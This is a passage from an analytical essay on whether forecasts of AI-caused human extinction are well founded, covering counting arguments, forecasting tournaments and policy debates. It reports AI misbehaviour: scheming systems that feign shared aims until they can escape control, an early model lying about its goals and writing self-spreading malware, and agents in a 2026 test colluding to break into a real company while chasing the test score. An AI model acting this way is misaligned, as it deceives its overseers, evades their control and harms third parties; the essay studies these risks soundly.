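But the answer depends on how we list the goals, even if we learn nothing new about the machines. If we divide the goals into two classes, those that leave people alive and those that don't, equal weighting gives a 50% chance of disaster. If we list 1,000 kinds of goal and only one is safe, the chance is 99.9%. If we count all the fatal goals as one kind and list 999 safe ones, such as a world with people and gardens or a world with people and music, the chance is 0.1%.

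Philosophers call the rule of equal weighting the principle of indifference, and many reject it because of such results. It works for a lottery because the machine is equally likely to draw any ball. Engineers design training to favour some kinds of behaviour over others, so it isn't equally likely to produce every goal.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) tested this kind of reasoning on a question whose answer we know. They were criticising the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about "scheming", in which an AI pretends to share its makers' aims until it can escape their control. The argument is that a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal and still behave well in training, so there are "more" possible schemers than honest systems.

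In their example, researchers train a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The network could get all 992 right by learning to add, or by memorising those answers and producing nonsense for every other pair. Each of the other pairs has one right answer and 19,998 wrong ones, so there are vastly more ways to memorise than to add. Such networks also do well on pairs they haven't seen, even though anyone who counted the ways would expect them to memorise.

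Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fail on new examples, and found that these bad networks were often very similar to good ones. Ordinary training still avoids the bad ones.

### Whether a better count still favours disaster

Some of those who replied to Belrose and Pope thought the two had counted the wrong things. In a tiny network with 20 switches, a simple rule that depends on 5 of them leaves the other 15 free, so 2^15 = 32,768 settings produce it. A complicated rule that depends on 15 switches leaves 5 free, so only 32 settings produce it. If we pick a setting at random, we are about 1,000 times as likely to get the simple rule. Addition is simpler than a long list of nonsense, so if we count settings, we should expect networks to learn to add.

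This keeps counting from producing the absurd result. A commenter under the essay argues that it doesn't make us safe, because a specific goal such as helpfulness takes more settings to specify than some goal or other. The commenter adds that a sufficiently capable machine would do well in training whatever its goal, since doing well would keep engineers from changing it. Good performance would then be very weak evidence of what its goal was.

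Another commenter asked what counting the possible goals adds once we weight each one by how likely training is to produce it. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%. The commenter also described an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. The program learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a few per cent of the training games, the program learned the intended goal of getting the coin, even though countless strange goals would have fitted the new training equally well.

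In the experiment, the program first learned the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, and the researchers corrected it easily, as their critics would expect. But the researchers could correct it only because they could build levels in which going right and getting the coin required different moves. With a superintelligence, we would want to distinguish a machine that behaves well from one that behaves well only until nobody can stop it, and the two would act alike in every test that engineers could safely run. The engineers could fake an opportunity to escape, but a clever enough machine might recognize that it was fake.

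This argument is stronger than the counting argument because it explains, without assuming anything about the number of goals, why good behaviour so far is limited evidence. However, it shows only that training may fail to settle the question, not that training will settle it badly. It therefore supports the claim that everyone may die better than the claim that everyone will.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a forum post, gives a more careful version of the counting argument, in which the conclusion holds only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. That condition is reasonable, but people who think AI will turn out well usually think training is such a reason, so they can accept the whole argument without changing their minds.

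Belrose and Pope are overconfident too. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, mainly because they think the arguments for it are bad. But bad arguments for scheming aren't evidence against it. They mention some features of training that might make scheming unlikely, such as a bias towards systems whose outputs change little when their inputs do, but they left the details for a later essay. They need that evidence to support their figure, just as people who make the opposite forecast need evidence for theirs.

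They also question step 2. In their view, saying that an AI has a goal only describes a pattern in its behaviour, so there may be no hidden goal for training to get wrong. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched harder, it would pick silly plans that happened to score well, such as cleaning the room for ever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the administrators. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* similarly suggests that the goal-directed systems companies want to sell may not be goal-directed in the sense that makes most goals dangerous. This is a good reason not to assume that every useful AI single-mindedly pursues a goal, but it is less reassuring about systems that companies train to carry out long projects by themselves.

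### How little it would cost to spare us

Step 4 is the claim that almost any unintended goal would be fatal. The usual reason is that power and resources help with nearly any goal, so machines with very different goals would all try to take them from us. Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tried to support this with a mathematical model in 2015, and Alexander Turner and colleagues with another in 2021. Thorstad challenges both in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, later called the field "partially founded on fundamentally confused ideas" in a memo against counting arguments.

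A machine that took nearly everything might still leave us enough to survive. In the discussion under the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter estimates that an advanced civilisation could keep humanity alive with much less than a trillionth of its resources, so a machine that cared about us enough to give up that share would spare us. A trillionth of humanity's income today is about $100 a year.

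Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine to end up with a whole collection of preferences, which makes a little concern for people more likely. Suppose it has 100, and each has an independent 5% chance of giving some weight to keeping people alive. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.

These numbers are made up, and the same calculation applies to preferences that would be better satisfied if we were gone. A machine might also satisfy a preference for contented people with something that resembles them, much as we satisfy a taste for ripe fruit with sweets. But we can't conclude that step 4 is true just because there are many possible goals. We would need to know something about the kinds of preference training produces.

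### Whether anything could count against the theory

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares make no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence and fit whatever happens into their theory afterwards. Most of the AI systems that millions of people use every day are polite and helpful. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is weak evidence, because companies repeatedly train the systems to sound friendly.

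Barnett and colleagues reply that we could say the same about anyone. If a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, she may be generous, or she may be planning to poison everybody. We dismiss the second explanation because we have no specific evidence for it. The comparison is a little unfair, since we have long experience of colleagues, and since an AI, unlike a colleague, has been modified until it seems generous.

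Yudkowsky and Soares do cite specific evidence, six kinds of misbehaviour from 2025. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, and other chatbots fed their users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say we should expect this from alien drives that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues consider the behaviour human rather than alien, since Hitler was human. But, as a reader on the forum objected, a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness might be dangerous enough.

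There is a limit to how far anyone can count misbehaviour as evidence while ignoring good behaviour. Suppose we are undecided between two theories. If training produces brittle, unintended drives, there is a 90% chance of a serious lapse in any given year. If training works well, the chance is 30%. After a year with a lapse, the probability of brittle drives rises from 50% to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

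After a year without one, it falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 12.5%.

Someone who becomes more worried after a lapse should therefore become less worried after a quiet year.

Yudkowsky and Soares can partly meet this requirement. They predict ordinary behaviour in ordinary conversations and strange behaviour under pressure or in unfamiliar situations. If each new system stayed kind as engineers put it into stranger and stranger situations, that would count against this prediction, though Yudkowsky and Soares limit how much. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they accept an encouraging finding about relatively weak systems and then give reasons why it matters little for a superintelligence.

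We can test the theory that training produces unintended drives, but we can't safely test the claim that those drives would be fatal in a superintelligence. That claim may still be true. Some forum readers think it is silly to demand experiments when the argument is a logical one, but a logical argument is only as certain as its premises. We can check our prediction about Stockfish by playing against it, and we have less reason to be sure of a prediction we can't check that way.

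The lapses also fit less alarming theories. Another forum reader describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. Researchers therefore knew that training could go wrong in this way before Yudkowsky's institute existed, and few of them concluded that AI would kill everyone.

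### Whether people would lose, and what they would see first

Kraus thinks the book leaves three questions unsettled. The first is how hard it is to align an AI, or give it the aims that people intend. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computers, where small mistakes can be disastrous and hard to repair. Kraus objects that other comparisons would make alignment look easier, and they concede this in their supplement.

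He puts more hope in using AI to help with the research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a wrong one. They may be right about a complete solution, but it is harder to rule out that weaker systems could do useful parts of the work while people can still check it.

Kraus also asks whether a hostile superintelligence would succeed. The chess analogy assumes that both players start with the same pieces, but even Stockfish can't beat a beginner if it has only a king. Kraus suggests limiting the machine's resources by tightening security at AI companies and biology laboratories and by using simpler AIs to watch for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could think thousands of times faster than we do, copy itself in minutes and find strategies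 that nobody has imagined. If there were many such systems, they might cooperate and leave us out.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, treats this as the strongest part of the book's case. It seems right that a sufficiently superior machine *could* kill us, as we could kill most animals, but killing everyone would still be difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many places and may adapt even after a global disaster. It also argues that evidence for one step towards extinction, such as a serious failure of control, is not automatically evidence for the next.

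Another dispute is about what happens before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the book's main story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a plague, and nobody ever suspects a machine. Kraus finds this implausible, since smaller incidents would probably have alarmed people by then. Barnett and colleagues also expect a long middle period in which AI systems, like Microsoft, are too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but can't take over the world. They say people will find and fix the systems' faults during this period.

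Yudkowsky and Soares think practice on weak systems won't be enough, because the methods have to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone. They compare this to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. The comparison is fair if the change from weak to dangerous systems is sudden. Engineers do sometimes get spacecraft to Mars, though, and they would do better if they could first test one a tenth of the way there, then a fifth. Whether AI can be tested in similar stages depends on how abruptly its abilities grow, and Kraus says the book doesn't make clear why the change should be so sudden.

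These three questions give some reason to doubt the word "will". Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once gave a journalist a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Suppose the forecast requires that alignment fails, that the machine then wins, and that nobody stops the project beforehand. To get 99.5% overall, each of these needs a probability of about 99.8%, given the ones before it. If each is 80%, the total is about 51%, which would be terrifying but would not justify the book's title.

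### What the incidents of 2026 add

In late 2025, sceptics could still say that little of what the forecast requires had happened. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness, or misalignment that was lethal and intractable. Barnett and colleagues wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone.

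In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser.) METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but many communicated with each other and joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

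Yudkowsky and Soares could have predicted something like this. The agents attacked a real company, which nobody had asked them to do, in pursuit of something that only resembled the goal of the test. The incident also makes it easier to believe that AI agents might cooperate against people's wishes. But Barnett and colleagues had said that the most plausible dangers were those with precedents, and they named reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the designers didn't intend. The attack fits that description well, since its aim was to understand the scoring and not to kill anyone.

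The events of July 2026 make it hard to maintain the sceptics' more reassuring claims, that AI systems show no strategic behaviour of their own and that their lapses stay inside conversations. They also make the story of Sable look less realistic, because OpenAI worked out within about a week that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it later paused some of its training. But people noticed and responded only after the damage was done, and the agents were far weaker than a superintelligence.

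The two sides differ more clearly about what they expect to happen next. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix faults, making each version easier to control than the last, as they say happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares expect new capabilities to bring out new faults.

To find out who is right, engineers could run each new model in a simulation and record how often it tries to attack something outside its task, as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose one model attempts an attack in 40% of runs and completes one in 5%, while its successor attempts one in 25% and completes one in 20%. The rise in completed attacks looks bad for Barnett and colleagues, but the newer model strays from its task less often and is only better at attacking. If attempts fell from one model to the next while skill rose, the sceptics would have good evidence that developers can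 correct these systems as they improve. If attempts kept rising despite the developers' repairs, step 3 would look stronger, but we would still have to find out whether such a system would have any reason to kill us.

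## The dispute over AI caution without reliable probabilities

Many people who worry about AI claim less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. They say people should be careful about building a superhuman machine because nobody knows what it would do. This position doesn't need a confident forecast of extinction, but it still faces the charge of symmetry, since not knowing what will happen might equally be a reason to go ahead.

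### Cowen's case for going ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen drew that conclusion in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he wrote that nobody is good at predicting the long-term or even medium-term effects of a radical new technology. When the printing press and fossil fuels were new, people had no real idea what they would bring. So he thinks "radical agnosticism" is the right response to forecasts of extinction. He calls extinction a distant possibility, but says the same of every other future anyone can describe.

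Cowen also thinks that people get gloomier the longer they argue about AI, because it is easier to describe how a society might be destroyed than how millions of people will adjust to a new technology. Deutsch said something similar about forecasters who count problems and leave out undiscovered solutions. This is a good reason not to trust a story of destruction just because it is vivid, though it doesn't show that the story is false.

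Cowen expects to be asked whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. Taleb would get off, but Cowen thinks we can't go back. For most of his life, America dominated much of the world and technology changed slowly. He believes that this period is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so we may as well gain something from the change. He concludes that "we should take the plunge" because AI could make intelligence widely available and help with other dangers. If America waits, he argues, China may set the terms instead, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement.

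Cowen thinks the danger deserves some attention, and he has funded some research on alignment. But in a May 2023 interview, which his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) introduces, he argued that the worriers need a more convincing case. He also thought them too willing to give the state power over people's lives because of a risk that is far from certain.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy and its reverse

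The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He says people used to reason this way about advanced AI, concluding that it was far off because they didn't know when it would arrive.

Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's post and considers three possibilities. The first is that things very rarely wipe out humanity, so we should assume that AI won't either unless somebody gives us strong evidence that it will. In reply, Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. Since no such ship has ever come before, the fact that none has killed us doesn't show that this one is safe.

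An estimate of the risk based on similar past cases depends on which cases we choose. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander replies that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which suggests a risk near 100%. His history is rough, and we don't know why most of those earlier species disappeared. Like the Earth's long survival, the list of inventions is weak evidence because only survivors could compile it.

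His second suggestion is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1%. Anyone can lower that figure by thinking of more outcomes, such as that the aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want to buy uranium. Counting a machine's possible goals had the same problem, but it made disaster look almost certain.

The third is that we should treat anything unproven as impossible. Alexander remembers doctors saying in early 2020 that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between people, before anyone had done the studies that might have found it.

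Alexander is right that we can't infer safety from ignorance, but we can't infer danger from it either. If we have no idea what the aliens want, it doesn't follow that they have come to kill us. Someone who says that AI will be terrible because nobody understands it makes the same mistake as someone who says it will be fine for that reason. Alexander doesn't make this mistake. He puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, so he thinks people will probably survive.

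Alexander says that if you know nothing about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. This can't be right in general, because the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as it did with a machine's goals. The rule works better as a demand that people who give a different probability explain why, which is how Alexander uses it against Cowen. The demand also applies to Alexander's own 33%, which he doesn't derive in the reply.

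Cowen's post also contains an argument that Alexander leaves mostly unanswered. Cowen claims that we can't safely stand still and that we will do better with AI than without it. Because this claim compares two options, it could be true even if the risk from AI is high. But Cowen supports it with forecasts. He predicts that the good effects of AI will considerably outweigh the bad, that countries won't cooperate, and that a delay would help China. These are medium-term predictions about a radical technology, which he says nobody is good at making. He can argue that they are better founded than a story about extinction, but then he has to compare the evidence for each and can't rely on agnosticism.

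A commenter under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* adds that engineers can say in advance that a certain design of nuclear power station might melt down, though nobody can say what nuclear power will do to society over two centuries. Whether people could control a superhuman AI is more like the question about the reactor design, but engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands how training gives an AI its goals.

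### Three ways to get a probability

If ignorance favours neither side, it would help to know how likely a disaster is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any existing estimate. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, or to private companies using them. But they think a government that restricts what people may do must explain why, and that citing a forecaster's 10% estimate isn't enough. People would likewise ask for evidence if two strangers told them there was an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

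Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to justify a probability in three ways. One is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change its estimate by 20% or so, but the estimate would still be accurate enough for its business. For extinction from AI, people have suggested looking at the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution, or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

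Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hit the Earth, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. In AI, researchers have estimated how much computing a human-level machine would need by assuming that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think this assumption is much shakier, and it doesn't show whether people could control the machine.

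That leaves personal judgement. A forecaster who can't explain her figure might still ask us to trust her because her earlier forecasts were good. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event unlike any other, and they show that a good record can hide a large error about rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to events whose real chance is one in a million.

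The second forecaster is wrong by a factor of 10,000 about those events, but her errors hardly affect her score. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, and for those events her forecast is off by less than one percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

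Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. But nobody has a record of 100,000 forecasts either, so Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that we can't tell from a forecaster's record whether to believe her when she says 1% and somebody else says one in a million.

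### The forecasting tournament and its results

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, made the most careful attempt to collect such judgements. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for several months in 2022, with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants made their own estimates, then discussed them in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded afterwards, so on the long-term questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts.

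The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, as Narayanan and Kapoor report them. A quarter of each group answered below the first figure, and a quarter answered above the last.

| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and a worried expert's estimate was at least a hundred times a calm superforecaster's. The organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, although participants could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave and found ordinary speculation. For example, participants suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, or that it might look for resources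 in space and leave us alone.

They also think such estimates are probably too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but they leave aside the reasons estimates might be too low, arguing that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That may be a fair rule for governments, but it isn't evidence that the estimates are too high.

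In 2025 the Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

The Institute surveyed another panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition was demanding, since the system had to outperform most professionals at every mainly non-physical job. The Institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

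It is tempting to conclude that the people who were wrong about mathematics must also be wrong about extinction. To see how far that follows, suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought there was a 40% chance of superhuman AI by 2100, and a 1% chance that it would then kill everyone. Her estimate of extinction was

0.4 × 0.01 = 0.4%,

close to the superforecasters' median. If the results in mathematics persuade her that superhuman AI is certain to arrive, her estimate rises to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. To reach 3% she would have to triple her estimate of what happens after it arrives, and a medal in mathematics is weak evidence about that.

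The errors are some evidence of greater risk, because people will have less time to learn how to control AI if it arrives sooner. But the Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk. The errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that dangerous AI is decades away, but they don't show whether the experts or the superforecasters were closer to the truth about extinction.

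### Deciding without a number

A government that refuses to use these probabilities still has to decide whether to restrict AI models. Suppose a rule restricting them would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, but would slow medical research and economic growth, doing as much harm as a million deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, so the rule would prevent eight million and be worth having. If the risk were 0.01%, the rule would prevent only 80,000. The rule's benefit equals its harm at a risk of one in 800, so a government that rejects it acts as if the risk were lower than that, even if no official has named a figure.

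The example assumes that the rule makes extinction less likely, but opponents of such rules doubt this. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could answer that comparing the risks of two policies is easier than estimating either one, as it is with higher and lower carbon emissions. But they would then need an argument about how restrictions would backfire, and a critic could ask how reliable that argument is.

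Another commenter explained why this comparison is harder for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can work out the chance of an impact if people do nothing, then ask how much a rocket would reduce it. AI poses no risk if people do nothing, because somebody has to build it. Companies also try to make their products controllable in order to sell them. A single figure for the chance of doom therefore mixes the danger with guesses about how people will respond, so a minister can't use it to tell what any particular law would achieve.

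### Resilience and the forecasts behind it

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their alternative in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They grant that others expect a superintelligence and that evidence may not settle the disagreement soon. So they want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

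Narayanan and Kapoor call their approach resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail. A hospital that keeps backups and practises working without its computers will cope better with a cyberattack, whether a teenager, a foreign government or an AI carried it out. They also recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, rules that make companies report accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more research on how people misuse AI. People could support all of these measures whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or at one in a million.

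They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. They argue that if everyone depends on a few companies' models, one flaw may endanger everyone, as when computer worms spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction, but they rely on several other forecasts. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in work where mistakes are serious, which would give regulators time to react. They also expect that nobody will put a system in charge of anything important until it has proved reliable at lesser tasks. They argue that a robot that broke traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would be redesigned long before it could turn the world into paperclips.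 They expect AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers, because a company can search its own software for weaknesses before criminals do.

These forecasts have better support than most stories about superintelligence. Tools that find software flaws far faster than a person have been freely available for years, and security engineers have made them a standard part of defence. But this support comes from past technologies, so it is weakest if AI turns out to be unlike them. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is a break from earlier inventions. It adds that the policy advice may still be right for a different reason, since not slowing down defenders matters more if AI is abnormal.

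The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also counts against the second forecast. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, rather than after proving themselves and being promoted to important work. Narayanan and Kapoor expected tests to be where people would safely discover that systems were unreliable. However, the agents attacked by exploiting weaknesses in computer security, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to improve security.

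"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements showed that it would miss. The paper contrasts this with nuclear war, arguing that more observations would do little to change an estimate of its likelihood. The distinction is useful, but a speculative risk can still be large. If we think the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be zero or 20%, we should act as if it were 10% until we learn more. Astronomers can also study an asteroid without increasing the danger, whereas people may be unable to get decisive evidence about superhuman AI without building the system they are worried about.

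Narayanan and Kapoor divide their proposals into four groups and say the first three will help whatever AI becomes. They acknowledge that the fourth, which includes releasing open models and encouraging competition, would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these proposals cautiously for now while preparing to change course. But Jonas's argument for delay is strongest for open models, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

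In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* to answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about AI and jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary regulation. They reply that controlling nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would have to become steadily harsher to keep working.

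This is a strong argument against relying on restrictions alone, but a few months may be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, and say that testing models before release could give defenders more time if governments do it well. They also admit that resilience requires lawmakers, agencies, hospitals and power companies to work together, which the American federal government has been bad at organising. So a comparison of resilience with restrictions should consider how well governments would actually carry out each.

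### Preparing before the evidence arrives

Others accept the uncertainty and argue that governments should start preparing now. *Radical Optionality* assumes that AI might transform the world within ten years, that nobody knows what dangers it would bring, and that governments will need years to build the institutions to oversee it. On these assumptions, a government that waits until it is certain would act too late. The argument doesn't need an estimate of the probability of extinction, but it does need a real chance that the technology will arrive soon.

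In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that the speed of technological change would be dangerous in itself. They imagine the inventions of the last hundred years arriving in ten. Less than a year would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been different and much riskier.

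MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of progress will likely happen in less than a decade, because the total amount of research AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people can do. The forecast is bold and depends on how much research can proceed without slow experiments. They acknowledge that particle physics and drug development would speed up less than mathematics. But the precautions they suggest include better institutions and AI tools to help people make decisions, which would be worth having even if progress were much slower.

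Slowing AI down requires a stronger argument than preparing for it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and countries would cooperate. The first step would reduce uncertainty, and someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could support it. The other two would delay benefits as well as dangers, so supporting them requires some reason to think the delay would make a disaster less likely. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested a few days later that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

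Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others also published a paper on the pace of AI that month. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Researchers can compare this forecast of AI's capabilities with measurements as they come in, and earlier forecasters erred mostly by expecting too little. But rapid progress doesn't necessarily make AI hostile. To justify slowing down, we also have to believe that people would use the extra time to make the systems safer, and that less careful developers wouldn't use it to catch up.

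### Who has to prove what

When nobody can supply the missing evidence, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, puts it on people who claim that a system is safe, because some failures would be irreversible. He points to commercial aviation, where engineers aim to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion per hour of flight. He thinks the evidence for a safety claim should be stronger when a failure would be worse, but he doesn't propose the aviation figure for AI, since nobody has the accident records needed to apply it.

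Navaie also looked at ten papers on alignment and found that none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is small and he was the only rater, but independent checks would be useful even to people who think the danger is slight.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. Their rule concerns what governments may forbid, and Navaie's concerns what researchers may claim, so the two can coexist until a company wants to release a system that nobody can show to be safe or dangerous. Navaie's rule would then require the company to wait, while Narayanan and Kapoor's would let it go ahead. Neither rule is a forecast, and choosing between them depends partly on how much we value liberty. But Navaie urges caution because the harm would be irreversible, and whether it would be is a factual question.

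The public debate seems to centre on factual disagreements of this kind. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into their premises. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Opposing arguments differed mainly about what causes what and what will happen, and less about values or the present state of the technology.

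For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to appear as they did for earlier technologies, such as spam filters for spam. Yampolskiy thinks that one failure could be final and that nobody can keep complex software free of errors for a hundred years. Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the language models had to fill in unstated premises in most of the arguments. Still, researchers can study the question this comparison raises, whether people can recover from a failure of control. After incidents like the one at Hugging Face, investigators can record how long a company takes to trace an attack to its own agents, and whether that time shrinks or grows as the agents become more capable.

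## What can support a forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe

Investigators can measure how long a company takes to trace an attack to its own AI agents, because such an attack has happened. No such records exist for an event that would end humanity, so anyone who forecasts one needs other support. The table compares the main warnings by what the people giving them claim to know, what they say nobody knows, and whether they hold frightening and hopeful forecasts to the same standard. It also includes Cowen, who argued for going ahead with AI.

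| Who | Claimed as known | Claimed as unknown | Same standard for hopes and fears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Large, hasty changes usually damage a working system | The distant effects of a technology | No. Well-grounded fears outrank hopes that are just as well grounded |
| Dupuy | Our way of life can't last much longer | How it will end, and what people may discover | No. He is sure of the decline but doubtful about remedies |
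| Taleb and colleagues, on crops | Modified genes can spread through a connected food system | What harm they would do | No. Gaps in the evidence count only towards danger |
| Norman and colleagues, on the coronavirus | Infections multiply, and travel spreads them | How contagious and deadly the virus was | Partly. They allowed for uncounted deaths but not for uncounted mild cases |
| Ord and colleagues, on the LHC | Experts' safety arguments are sometimes wrong | How dangerous the collider is if this argument is wrong | Mostly, though they ask for evidence only from people who say the risk is low |
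| Weitzman | More carbon dioxide means more warming | How much warming, and how much damage | Partly. He distrusts rough estimates of mild damage but uses rough estimates of extreme warming |
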